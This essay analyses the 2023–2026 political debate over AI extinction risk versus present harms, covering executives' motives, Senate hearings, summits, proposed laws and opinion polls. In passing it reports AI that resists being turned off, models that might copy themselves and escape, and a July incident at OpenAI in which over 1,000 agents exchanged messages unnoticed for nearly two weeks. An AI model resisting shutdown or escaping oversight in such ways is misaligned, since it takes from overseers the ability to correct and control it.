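Some people with a financial stake in AI say that the risk of extinction is a distraction. In June 2023 Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, told the Financial Times that such fears were overblown and distracted people from "real risks with this technology" (Fortune, 2023). Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said around the time of the British AI summit that November that speculation about the future should not crowd out nearer problems. Meta was then letting anyone download its models for free, and strict rules on dangerous models would have made that difficult.

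Andrew Ng, a prominent computer scientist who also founds and funds AI companies, made the argument at more length. In a letter that June, *Existential Risk?*, he wrote that he struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction. He cited Bender's view that such talk distracts from real harms. He also thought that regulators who spent their time preventing AI from launching nuclear weapons would have less time for privacy, transparency and competition laws, which would be less convenient for technology companies. He also approvingly cited the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who had called the fears another moral panic about a new technology.

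Bender and Andreessen can both use the claim that extinction is a distraction, even though she wants much stricter control of AI companies and he has long argued for less. This is possible because the claim is about what lawmakers should ignore and leaves open what they should do instead. Ng was unusually open to correction. He said he had an ethical responsibility to keep an open mind, given his respect for Hinton and Bengio, and planned to interview people who might explain the danger to him.

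If a commercial interest discredits a warning, it should also discredit a reassurance. Gomez, Clegg and Ng all had reasons to prefer lighter rules on advanced models, but that does not make them wrong. Bender's argument is also no weaker because executives have used it.

### Amodei, Sacks and the cost of a rule

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei (2026) called for a slowdown and acknowledged that people had accused Anthropic of hype and regulatory capture for its earlier advocacy. He wanted independent evaluators to work inside AI companies, companies in democracies to agree on limits, and governments to coordinate worldwide. He wrote that this could give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". That claim helps his critics, because an agreement among leading companies that protects their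 commercial advantage would look rather like a cartel to a competition lawyer. Amodei accepted that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump and had designed the administration's hands-off policy, replied the same day. He told the companies to go ahead and to stop pretending they needed anyone's permission, according to Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*. This was a fair challenge to any executive who says his own product may be catastrophic. But a company that slows down alone may fall behind a less careful one, and then the world has lost time without becoming safer.

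On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, place evaluators inside companies, and limit how fast AI may be used to build better AI. VandeHei and Allen report that companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next, and that Amodei suggested letting the government stop a company from training or releasing a model. He argued that only a law could bind every company, and said that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by six weeks.

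Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture". He argued that it imposed fixed costs, which large laboratories could absorb but the makers of many small, specialized models could not. Suppose, hypothetically, that complying costs $30 million a year. That is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company with $30 billion, but half for one with $60 million. The larger company might willingly accept the expense if it drove the smaller one out of the market.

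Whether this would happen depends on which companies the law covers. In October, Sacks had objected to a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He objected because the bill treated any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as a frontier system. Computing gets cheaper every year, so a fixed threshold will eventually cover small companies. He said some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. California's vetoed bill had already addressed this problem by adding a threshold for training cost, so a startup that trained a model for $5 million would have stayed exempt however many operations it used.

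A dollar threshold could exempt dangerous models. VandeHei and Allen note that AI safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially those that people can download and strip of safeguards. If cheap models become dangerous, a law would have to cover them to protect the public, which would burden small companies. A rule can therefore be necessary and also help Anthropic's business. Lawmakers can reduce this conflict by paying for the tests from public funds or by charging companies in proportion to their revenue. An executive's response to such an amendment would be better evidence of his motives than another essay.

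### What a lay reader should make of a motive

Most people cannot check the technical arguments about AI, so they have to rely partly on who makes them. A warning is evidence of danger only to the extent that the speaker would be less likely to give it if there were no danger. In the language of probability,

odds after the warning = odds before × P(warning if the danger is real) / P(warning if it is not).

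Suppose a woman puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and an independent scientist warns her about it. She thinks there was a 60% chance he would warn her if the danger were real and a 10% chance if it were not. The warning is six times as likely if the danger is real, so her odds become 6 to 9, or 40%. If the warning comes instead from an executive who profits from alarm, she might put those chances at 90% and 75%. The ratio is then only 1.2, and her estimate rises to about 12%.

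If she decides that the executive would have given the warning whatever he believed, the ratio is 1 and she should stay at 10%, not go lower. Proof of a selfish motive means his warning is no longer evidence of danger, but it isn't evidence of safety. Someone who had never thought about AI, and who dismisses the risk because Altman profits from talking about it, is still basing her opinion on Altman.

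She should also avoid treating warnings from people with the same motive as independent evidence. Twenty executives who would all gain from the same law provide little more evidence than one. A retired professor, a former employee who gave up shares and a government scientist together provide more, because they have different things to gain. Admissions deserve more weight than general alarm. Amodei wrote that incidents similar to the attack on Hugging Face, though less severe, had happened at Anthropic, an admission that would not obviously help a company about to sell shares.

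Surveys suggest that the public already discounts what companies say, at least about themselves. When Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans in 2018, university researchers and the US military were the most trusted to develop AI, each by about half the respondents. Fewer trusted technology companies. In April 2025 the Pew Research Center reported that 59% of Americans had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. Officials have also grown tired of the executives. In October 2026, Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, described them as becoming "a monumental political liability", and Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, wrote in the conservative National Review that Amodei's proposals had met a chilly reception outside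 Anthropic.

These surveys asked whom people trust to build or regulate AI, not whom they believe about its dangers. Someone who thinks AI companies are greedy and careless has reason to doubt Amodei's essays, but also to expect an accident. Critics who attack the companies' honesty may therefore lower trust in the people giving the warnings while making the danger seem more likely.

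## What hearings, summits and laws gave attention to

In surveys, people seem able to fear extinction from AI without giving up their other worries about it. A senator gets only about seven minutes at a hearing, so raising one problem leaves less time for others. Official agendas are therefore a likely place for extinction to displace other problems, if it does so anywhere. Problems that politicians already know could also keep extinction off the agenda.

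### The Senate in May and July 2023

On 16 May 2023, two weeks before the extinction statement, Altman testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, a psychologist known for criticizing current AI, testified with him. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, played a clone of his own voice reading an introduction written by ChatGPT. He then listed harms he said people had already seen, including disinformation, housing discrimination and harassment of women.

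Extinction came up early in the hearing, but a misunderstanding turned the discussion to jobs. According to the transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Blumenthal read Altman a sentence Altman had written, which called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind, since job losses were Blumenthal's own biggest nightmare, and Altman talked about jobs in reply. Marcus then said that he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had never told the senators what was. Altman replied that he feared the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", which could happen in many ways, but he did not name extinction as one of them.

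Most senators asked about matters they already worked on. Amy Klobuchar, who chaired the committee that handles election law, had asked ChatGPT for a tweet about long lines at a polling place, and it wrote one directing voters to a made-up address. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee asked who should be paid when software imitates Garth Brooks. Jon Ossoff wondered whether police might one day seek a search warrant because a model had predicted a crime.

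John Kennedy was an exception. He asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use the technology to kill everyone, and to name the rules they would write. Altman said he would create an agency to license the most capable systems, and would test whether a model could copy itself and escape. Later Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, read out his running list of risks: lost jobs, lost privacy, manipulation of behaviour and opinions, and damage to elections. He asked whether he had missed anything. His list covered the dangers of AI "even in its current form", which may be why it left out extinction.

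Marcus observed that they had "hardly talked at all about long-term risk", though he did not think AI had reached that stage. Altman thought it was appropriate to spend most of the time on current risks, but he wanted some spent on later ones. Montgomery came closest to the distraction claim. She did not want plans for a new agency to slow down rules for "real risks right now", and she warned against failing to hold companies accountable for harms they were already causing. She was worried about delay but did not blame it on talk of extinction. Her employer, IBM, also preferred rules on how people use AI to rules on the technology itself.

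Others described the agenda similarly. The law firm Akin Gump (2023) told clients that the senators were concerned about intellectual property, disinformation, privacy and jobs. Josh Hawley's Senate office put elections and company liability in the headline of *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing* (2023).

The subcommittee met again on 25 July to hear Amodei, Bengio and Stuart Russell, all of whom had signed at least one of that spring's warnings. In the second transcript, also published as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Blumenthal now spoke of "potentially even human extinction" and proposed an agency that would research countermeasures against AI that resists being turned off. He said the witnesses' written testimony had reinforced the public's nightmares. The extinction statement had come out between the two hearings, so the warnings probably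 did put the subject on the agenda.

His first question, however, was about the 2024 election, which he said focused the attention of Congress better than anything else. Russell, who had spent most of a decade studying how people could keep control of machines more powerful than themselves, was soon explaining how AI could write personalized disinformation for a million voters "before lunch". Hawley asked Amodei about Google's stake in Anthropic and said the "true nightmare" was a world in which one, two or three corporations controlled AI. Klobuchar asked about criminals who imitate a granddaughter's voice to empty her grandmother's account. Blackburn said the country singer Martina McBride had refreshed a Spotify playlist 13 times before it offered a song by a woman.

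Amodei had sorted the risks into short, medium and long term, and he focused his opening remarks on the medium-term danger that AI would help people make biological weapons within two or three years. AI safety groups did not seem to resent the wide range of questions. In *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023), the Center for AI Policy praised the discussion of existential risk and noted that privacy, misinformation and jobs also came up. In *US Senate Hearing ‘Oversight of AI* (2023), the Future of Life Institute's statement for the day, Aguirre mentioned discrimination and disinformation before catastrophe.

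The senators made some of their choices with elections in mind, but more out of regret over social media, which they believed Congress had failed to regulate in time. They kept returning to it at both hearings, and saw AI as a second chance to deal with privacy, children's safety and false information. The risk of extinction had to compete with all three for their attention.

The witness lists support the critics' case better. Three of the six people who testified at the two hearings were executives of AI companies. The witnesses included no one whom AI had harmed and none of the scholars who had made the social-justice case that spring. The senators themselves raised many present harms, but the witnesses they questioned mostly worked on other subjects.

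### An executive order and a summit

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. It required companies to share safety test results for their most powerful models with the government, and required agencies to guard against AI-designed biological threats. It also dealt with fraud, privacy, the effects on workers, and discrimination by landlords and in public benefits. Buolamwini, who had complained that month that talk of hypothetical dangers diverted resources and lawmakers' attention, called the order "quite comprehensive".

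Attention to extinction clearly did not keep her concerns out of the order. But an executive order can be as long as a president likes, so it is a weak test of whether the two sets of concerns compete.

The first global AI Safety Summit, a two-day meeting of governments, companies and researchers, opened on 1 November at Bletchley Park, the British wartime codebreaking centre. Three of the four roundtables on risk were about catastrophic dangers: misuse of the most advanced models, unpredictable leaps in their abilities, and loss of control. The fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said they did not mean "to minimise the wider societal risks", including bias and mass automation, but thought existing international work and national laws could deal with those better.

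This division of work is sensible because an engineered virus crosses borders, whereas Britain can ban a biased hiring program on its own. But this division helps the victims of bias only if someone in their own country takes up their case. The United States had no national privacy law, as several senators had complained in May, and Britain had no general law on AI.

Just before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals called it a "missed opportunity" in a letter to Rishi Sunak, then prime minister. The Trades Union Congress and two digital-rights groups coordinated the letter. The signatories objected that the event was closed, that it focused on remote existential risks from AI systems, and that the companies building those systems were helping to shape the rules. They said it had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. The complaint about the guest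 list was largely fair, although the organisers had invited a few groups that study present harms, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute. Companies had more seats than the people their products affect, and devoting every roundtable to bias would not have changed that.

Kamala Harris, then the American vice-president, took up the same argument on the day the summit opened. In a speech at the US embassy in London, she acknowledged that AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons could endanger humanity's existence. She then asked whether it was not also "existential" for an old man when he loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm, for a woman when an abusive partner threatens her with deepfake images, or for a family when a young father is jailed because of biased face recognition.

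Whittaker and Buolamwini had used the word in the same way. Harris gave their usage the authority of the White House when official interest in extinction was at its height. But in the same speech she announced the US AI Safety Institute, which would test advanced models for dangerous abilities. She wanted a wider definition of safety and did not ask anyone to stop working on catastrophic risks.

The Bletchley summit is the best evidence that officials spent time on extinction risk that they would otherwise have spent on present harms. But it lasted only two days, and the protest and Harris's speech brought those harms publicity they would not have had in an ordinary week.

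### The turn to growth in 2025

France and India co-hosted the next big summit, the AI Action Summit, in Paris in February 2025. Its five themes were AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. President Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI. JD Vance, the new American vice-president, told the delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

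About 60 countries signed a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, which covered inequality between countries and AI's energy use. Environmental and social concerns had therefore gained attention since the Bletchley summit. The United States and Britain refused to sign, and the British government said the declaration contained too little on national security and on how global governance would work in practice.

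At the Paris summit, the protests came from AI safety advocates. Bengio said leaders were not taking the risks seriously enough. Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity", the same phrase unions and campaigners had used about Bletchley.

Several other developments probably explain this shift better than the arguments of the 2023 critics do. President Trump had taken office three weeks earlier and wanted fewer rules. In January the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a cheap and capable model, which persuaded some Europeans that they could still compete. In Britain, Keir Starmer's new government had just endorsed the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*. In his foreword, Starmer called AI "a unique chance to boost growth" and said that Britain had to keep moving fast. Leaders who want investment have their own reasons to avoid the subject of extinction, whether or not they care about biased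 software.

Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, which ended both the duty to report safety tests and the civil-rights instructions. This fits this explanation, because if the two concerns had been competing mainly with each other, one should have gained when the other lost.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have banned most state regulation of AI for ten years, including rules on deepfakes and biased hiring as well as catastrophic risk. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.

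Britain is a partial exception, because its officials kept their attention on some catastrophic dangers while dropping a present harm. Three days after the Paris summit, the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute would concentrate on crime and national security, including chemical and biological weapons, and would not focus on bias. Officials were making AI safety more acceptable to security ministries and to Washington, and they did not say that extinction was the more urgent problem.

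The Senate Commerce Committee's hearing of 8 May 2025 was titled "Winning the AI Race". Altman testified with Brad Smith of Microsoft, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD and Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power. The chairman, Ted Cruz, wanted AI to have the kind of light regulation that he believed had helped the early internet, and much of the questioning concerned China, chips and electricity. Altman, who two years earlier had put a licensing agency first among his proposals to Senator Kennedy, said that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing a model would be "disastrous" for America's lead. The main argument against strict safety rules that day was that the United States could lose to China, and it applied equally to strict rules on bias.

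Other hearings that year show how much the chair influences which risks get attention. In June a House committee on competition with China heard from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, called artificial superintelligence one of the largest existential threats and asked whether any country, including her own, might lose control of it. In September Hawley chaired a hearing at which parents described the suicides of teenage sons who had confided in chatbots. Those deaths had evidently not displaced his concern about superintelligence, because within two weeks he and Blumenthal had introduced a bill that would make developers submit advanced systems to federal tests for dangers including loss of control.

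India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, under the motto "People, Planet, Progress". One of its seven working groups was on safe and trusted AI, and the others covered subjects such as skills, inclusion, science and wider access to computing power. One in seven is a much smaller share than Bletchley's three roundtables in four, but the comparison exaggerates the change because the Bletchley figure counts only the sessions on risk, while the Delhi figure covers the whole programme.

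The host's interests again explain much of the summit's focus. India wanted to speak for countries that fear missing the benefits of AI, and American companies do not serve many of its languages and farmers well. Warnings of extinction and campaigns against data centres may both seem remote to a delegate from a country with few data centres.

### Sanders, Casar and the oligarchs

In 2026 loss of control over AI became a political issue again, partly because of people on the left. In March Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national halt to building data centres. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, published by Sanders's Senate office, described the purpose as "to ensure the safety of humanity", and Sanders complained that billionaires were making decisions for everyone else. The halt would last until Congress passed a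 law to protect working families, privacy, civil rights and humanity's future, a combination that makes it hard to call any one of these concerns a distraction from the others.

Other politicians followed during the summer. Members of both parties introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in late July, according to Fortune (2026). On 3 September Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced a bill that Bernie Sanders's Senate office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* sets out in detail. It would:

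- ban superintelligent AI permanently;
- pause advanced development until a new federal regulator had made rules;
- create a cabinet-level agency to find and remove dangerous abilities, and to supervise the destruction of any superintelligence;
- commit the United States to seeking a ban in the rest of the world.

Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. People who broke the proposed law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

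Sanders and Casar's summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence in two ways. The first covers systems that can plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", which is what AI safety advocates fear. The second covers any system that matches or exceeds human thinking across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A judge might decide that some existing products meet the second definition, so the bill could ban much more than its sponsors intend.

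Sanders's reasons would appeal to both camps. He said companies were losing control of their technology, with "potentially cataclysmic results", and that a handful of "Big Tech oligarchs" should not decide humanity's future. Casar said advanced AI was less regulated than the average food truck. In 2023, Lazar and colleagues feared that rules against rogue AI would strengthen the executives who were asking for them. That concern applies less to a ban, because even the richest companies would have to obey it.

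The provisions are narrower than the speeches. They deal with dangerous abilities and loss of control, and do not specifically address biased scores, wages or electricity bills. The two bills are compatible, although someone who believes the distraction claim might point out that Sanders moved from data centres to superintelligence in six months. The July incident at OpenAI happened between the two bills, and the sponsors cited it, saying that more than 1,000 AI agents had exchanged tens of thousands of messages and that the company took nearly two weeks to notice.

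Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a milder Stop Rogue AI Act on the same day. It would have a federal standards institute publish voluntary guidelines for deploying AI agents, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams. By September, some members of Congress had moved from debating whether such systems needed legislation to debating how strictly to control them.

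Many on the left disagreed with Sanders. *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), an article in the American socialist magazine Jacobin, describes activists who still saw such warnings as a distraction. Bills are also an easy way for a senator to give an issue attention, and neither of Sanders's has become law.

### The Manchester Compact

Manthorpe reported in *Andy Burnham’s AI Question* that Andy Burnham and his team did not see AI as a priority in itself when he became Britain's prime minister in the summer of 2026. In July Burnham created an AI taskforce, which the government said would transform public services and "unlock growth and prosperity".

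After the September warnings and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, the former minister Darren Jones wrote to Burnham and the heads of the United Nations and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, to ask for a treaty. Jones noted that people were describing the danger as anything from the end of humanity to "marketing hype" before companies sold shares. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* quotes his letter as saying, "Either way, governments must now step in." This usefully answers the suspicion about motives, since a government has reason to supervise a company whether it is dangerous or misleading investors.

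Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* that by 22 September Burnham was planning to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to broker a global agreement on AI. On 30 November he gave details to the Liaison Committee, made up of the MPs who chair the House of Commons' other committees. He warned that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement, and said nations had to agree that people must always keep control of it.

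Burnham named the proposed agreement the Manchester Compact, after the city where he had been mayor. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists its four "guardrails". People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should check their work. The public should be confident that AI is a force for good, built for science and medicine and kept from "bad actors". The guardrails do not name discrimination, working conditions or energy use, so the unions that protested about Bletchley could make much the same complaint about Manchester. The fourth guardrail could, however, be read broadly enough to include these issues.

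New evidence explains some of the change since July. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the AI Security Institute had told Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody can reliably show they will work on more powerful systems. Diplomacy probably explains some of it too, since a country with no AI company to match the largest American ones can still hope to host negotiations between others.

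Burnham was also responding to an attack the week before on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits to many of the poorest people in Britain. Investigations were continuing, but he said the speed and nature of the attack suggested that AI tools had enabled it. He promised a review of every department's defences and a law requiring essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, with tougher fines for those that cut corners. The budget had already set aside £500 million for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, for AI-powered cyber defences and for testing advanced models. Loss of control made the headlines that day, but the promised law, with its deadlines and fines, dealt with ordinary hacking. The plan for controlling AI still depended on what other governments would agree to in 2027.

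## How the public and experts rank AI against other threats

American opinion about extinction from AI changed far less between 2023 and early 2026 than American politics did. In April 2023, 46% of Americans were concerned that AI would end the human race, and three years later 45% were. By September 2026 liberals had become much more worried, although many of the people who call the danger a distraction are on the left. But when pollsters ask people to choose the most likely causes of extinction, AI ranks well behind nuclear war and climate change.

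### The same question from 2023 to 2026

Pollsters have rarely repeated a question about AI for long enough to show a trend, according to Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* The polling company YouGov, however, has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI "will cause the end of the human race".

YouGov (2023) first asked people how concerned they were about extinction by AI on 3 April 2023, twelve days after the pause letter, in a survey of 20,810 adults. Earlier questions in the survey covered machines overtaking human intelligence and the proposed pause, and mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity", which might have led people to express more concern. To check, YouGov asked another 1,000 people a few days later without that introduction, and let them answer that extinction by AI was impossible. One in ten chose that answer,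 but the total share who were concerned did not change. YouGov (2023) repeated the question that November and has asked it several times since.

| Date of survey | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 19% | 27% | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 18% | 28% | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 18% | 25% | 43% |
| March 2025 | – | – | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 16% | 27% | 43% |
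| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 18% | 27% | 45% |

The two latest surveys each have a margin of error of about four points, so the difference between 46% and 45% is not meaningful. The fall to 37% reported by YouGov (2025) is probably too large to be chance. The low point came a month after the Paris summit, when governments were talking about growth rather than danger. Concern would also have fallen if the distraction claim had persuaded people, but concern recovered by June even though critics remained active that year, when Bender and Hanna published *The AI Con*.

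Meanwhile, Americans became more negative about AI in general. The share who expected its effects on society to be negative rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025, and was 46% in the April 2026 survey by YouGov (2026). The Pew Research Center asks people whether they are more concerned or more excited about AI in daily life. In 2021, the concerned outnumbered the excited by about two to one, according to *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026). By June 2026, 52% were more concerned and 9% were more excited, a ratio of more than five to one.

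These questions do not mention extinction, and people have many other reasons to dislike AI. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) links this wariness to young people's fears for their jobs. An AP-NORC poll found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast (Scripps News, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026), but someone worried only about their job could agree with that.

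### Why one poll found 45% and another 73%

In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 73% of Americans were very (38%) or somewhat (35%) concerned that "future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival". In another poll that month, about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

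Quinnipiac's 73% is not directly comparable with YouGov's 45% from April. Some of the difference may reflect a real rise in concern, since several chief executives called for a slowdown that month. But Quinnipiac asked whether AI *could potentially threaten* survival, whereas YouGov asks whether it *will cause* the end of the human race, and a threat need not end in extinction. Questions like Quinnipiac's were already drawing high figures in 2023, when 76% of American voters in a poll for the AI Policy Institute said AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence.

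The pollsters also recruit respondents differently. Quinnipiac called random phone numbers for its March 2026 survey, while YouGov questions people who have volunteered for its online panel. Roser left volunteer panels out of his comparison because they can give badly biased results. His example is a poll of volunteers in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew put the same question to a randomly recruited panel, 3% agreed. Such bias matters less when a pollster repeats the same question, so YouGov's trend is more trustworthy than its exact percentages.

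People can also say they are concerned about something they think very unlikely. In YouGov's second survey of April 2023, a quarter of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that an alien invasion would wipe out humanity. Earlier in the questioning, 43% of the same people were concerned about human extinction from any cause, fewer than the 46% who were then concerned about extinction by AI, which is just one possible cause. Early in 2026, YouGov found 41% concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, again slightly fewer than were concerned about AI that spring.

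Naming a cause probably makes a disaster easier to picture, and so more worrying. Some people may also interpret the question as asking how bad extinction would be. This helps to explain why so many people are concerned even though Rethink Priorities found that the most common estimate of the chance of extinction is around 1%.

### The growing worry among liberals

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of American liberals concerned that AI would end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% by September 2026, while the share of conservatives hardly changed, going from 45% to 44%. Later that month, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

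Concern among liberals rose by 19 points, which is evidence against the view that the distraction claim has destroyed belief in AI risk. AI ethics advocates and climate campaigners speak mostly to audiences on the left, so liberals have probably heard the claim more often than conservatives have. If it had a large effect on belief, liberal concern should have fallen, or at least risen more slowly than conservative concern.

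Other influences may have outweighed the claim. President Trump sided with the AI industry against regulation, which gave liberals a new reason to distrust the industry, and Sanders was campaigning for a ban on superintelligence. Conservatives heard Trump call concerns about AI a hoax.

The critics may have helped to raise liberal concern about AI risk. Liberals who have read for three years that AI companies exploit workers, pollute the air and answer to nobody may find it easier to believe that these companies will also lose control of an AI system. They may have accepted the critics' other claims about the companies without ever accepting that extinction is a fantasy.

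### AI's place among the threats

Since 2016 YouGov has asked British people which causes, if any, are most likely to make humanity extinct, letting them choose up to three from a list. The share choosing robots or artificial intelligence was 5% in 2016 and 7% in February 2022, then rose to 17% by mid-2023 (YouGov, 2023). No other cause's share rose in those 15 months, but AI was still far behind nuclear war (55%), climate change (38%) and pandemics (29%).

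Russia's invasion of Ukraine changed the ranking even more abruptly. In January 2022, the month before the invasion, YouGov (2022) found that 43% of Britons chose nuclear war and 42% chose climate change. After the invasion, 61% chose nuclear war, while climate change was almost unchanged at 41%. Respondents could choose up to three threats, and not everyone had used all three choices, so people could add nuclear war without dropping climate change.

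AI's later gain of ten points seems to have taken little support from the other causes. Climate change fell by three points between early 2022 and 2023, which could be chance. Nuclear war fell by six, probably because the shock of the invasion was wearing off, but it then recovered. In January 2025 about two-thirds of Britons chose it, according to *UK Public Opinion says Nuclear War is Biggest Threat of Extinction*, from the disarmament group London CND. By this measure AI has not displaced public concern about nuclear war, though disarmament campaigners may have lost donors and headlines.

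Fewer people name AI as a threat when they aren't given a list to choose from. Rethink Priorities (2024) asked British adults to name the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next 100 years. Only 9% named AI, about as many as named natural disasters. Climate change came first with 58%, followed by nuclear weapons with 42% and pandemics with 37%. YouGov's list probably reminds some people of AI who would not otherwise have thought of it.

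Few Britons put AI among the top three threats in 2023, but 64% wanted the government to make realistic plans for dealing with it, up from 44% a year earlier and 27% in 2016. About as many wanted plans for meteorites, while more than 80% wanted them for nuclear threats, pandemics and climate change. Many people therefore wanted the government to prepare for AI without thinking it as dangerous as nuclear war, and they could have agreed with the mildest reading of the extinction statement.

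The public also ranks extinction low among the dangers of AI. In YouGov's April 2026 survey, 18% of Americans were very concerned about it, compared with 63% about deepfakes, 54% about the loss of privacy and 45% about jobs. Bias ranked last among the 15 other dangers listed, but 37% were very concerned about it, twice as many as about extinction. After three years of warnings, the public's priorities were much closer to those of AI ethics advocates than to those of AI safety advocates.

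### Two pictures of the same public

In late June 2025, 43% of Americans surveyed by YouGov were concerned that AI would end the human race. In mid-August, YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 Americans to choose up to three of the most likely causes of extinction, and 16% chose AI. It came fifth, after nuclear war (55%), climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%) and an asteroid (22%).

More than four in ten Americans worry about extinction by AI, while about one in six think it is one of the most likely ways for humanity to end. AI safety advocates and their critics can therefore each cite an accurate figure that supports their side.

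If both surveys had questioned the same 100 people, 43 would be concerned about AI and 16 would choose it as a likely cause. At least 27 would therefore be concerned about AI but not choose it. For example, someone who worries about nuclear war, climate change, a new pandemic and AI, in that order, would count towards the 43% but use up their three choices before reaching AI.

The limit of three choices does not explain the whole gap. The percentages for all the causes add up to 208, and 10% of people said they didn't know, so the rest chose about 2.3 causes each on average. Many people must have had a choice left that they didn't use for AI. They may be concerned about AI because the harm would be terrible if it went wrong, but think it less likely than nuclear war to wipe out humanity.

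The August question also doesn't measure what people want governments to do first, because it sets no time limit. Someone who expects an asteroid to end the human race in 50 million years can sensibly choose asteroids and still want Congress to deal with AI this year. When YouGov asked about concern in April 2023, AI was ahead of asteroids, by 46% to 37%. It still came fifth of nine, because nuclear weapons and world war, which almost everyone would treat as a single threat, were listed separately.

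In the August ranking, 56% of Democrats and 12% of Republicans chose climate change, while 12% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans chose AI. The gap on AI could be chance, but it would also appear if Democrats shared climate campaigners' priorities. A year later, liberals were much more concerned than conservatives about extinction by AI, though they may still have ranked climate change above it.

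### Voters who expect extinction and vote on other things

The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered American voters that ended on 3 June. Of these, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues.

Of all voters, 25% thought AI was likely to cause extinction but did not name it among their top two issues. Only about 2% thought extinction likely and also named AI. The other 4% who named AI did not expect it to cause extinction, and presumably cared about other issues, such as jobs or data centres. AI may therefore climb the list of issues at the next election without any more voters believing in the extinction risk.

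Voters can rank AI below other issues and still care about it. Someone who cannot pay his rent has good reason to put the cost of living first, whatever he expects of AI. He may also think that no politician can do anything about extinction, or that it is decades away. Climate change is similar, since people can accept that the planet is warming and still vote on the price of petrol.

Lakshya Jain, The Argument's director of political data, thinks voters treat the danger from AI as theoretical because they do not see it in their own lives. He expects opinion to move fast if that changes. British fear of nuclear war moved fast in early 2022, when Russia's invasion of Ukraine raised it by 18 points within weeks, even though nuclear weapons were no more destructive than before.

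### The scientists' 3% and 5%

Scientists' answers also give different impressions depending on the question. An April 2026 *Nature* article, "AI doom warnings are getting louder. Are they realistic?", reported that 3% of AI scientists name extinction as their top worry. In the survey that Bengio cited in 2023, the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction-scale harm at 5%. A critic can cite the 3% as evidence that experts are relaxed, while an AI safety advocate can cite the 5% as evidence that they are alarmed.

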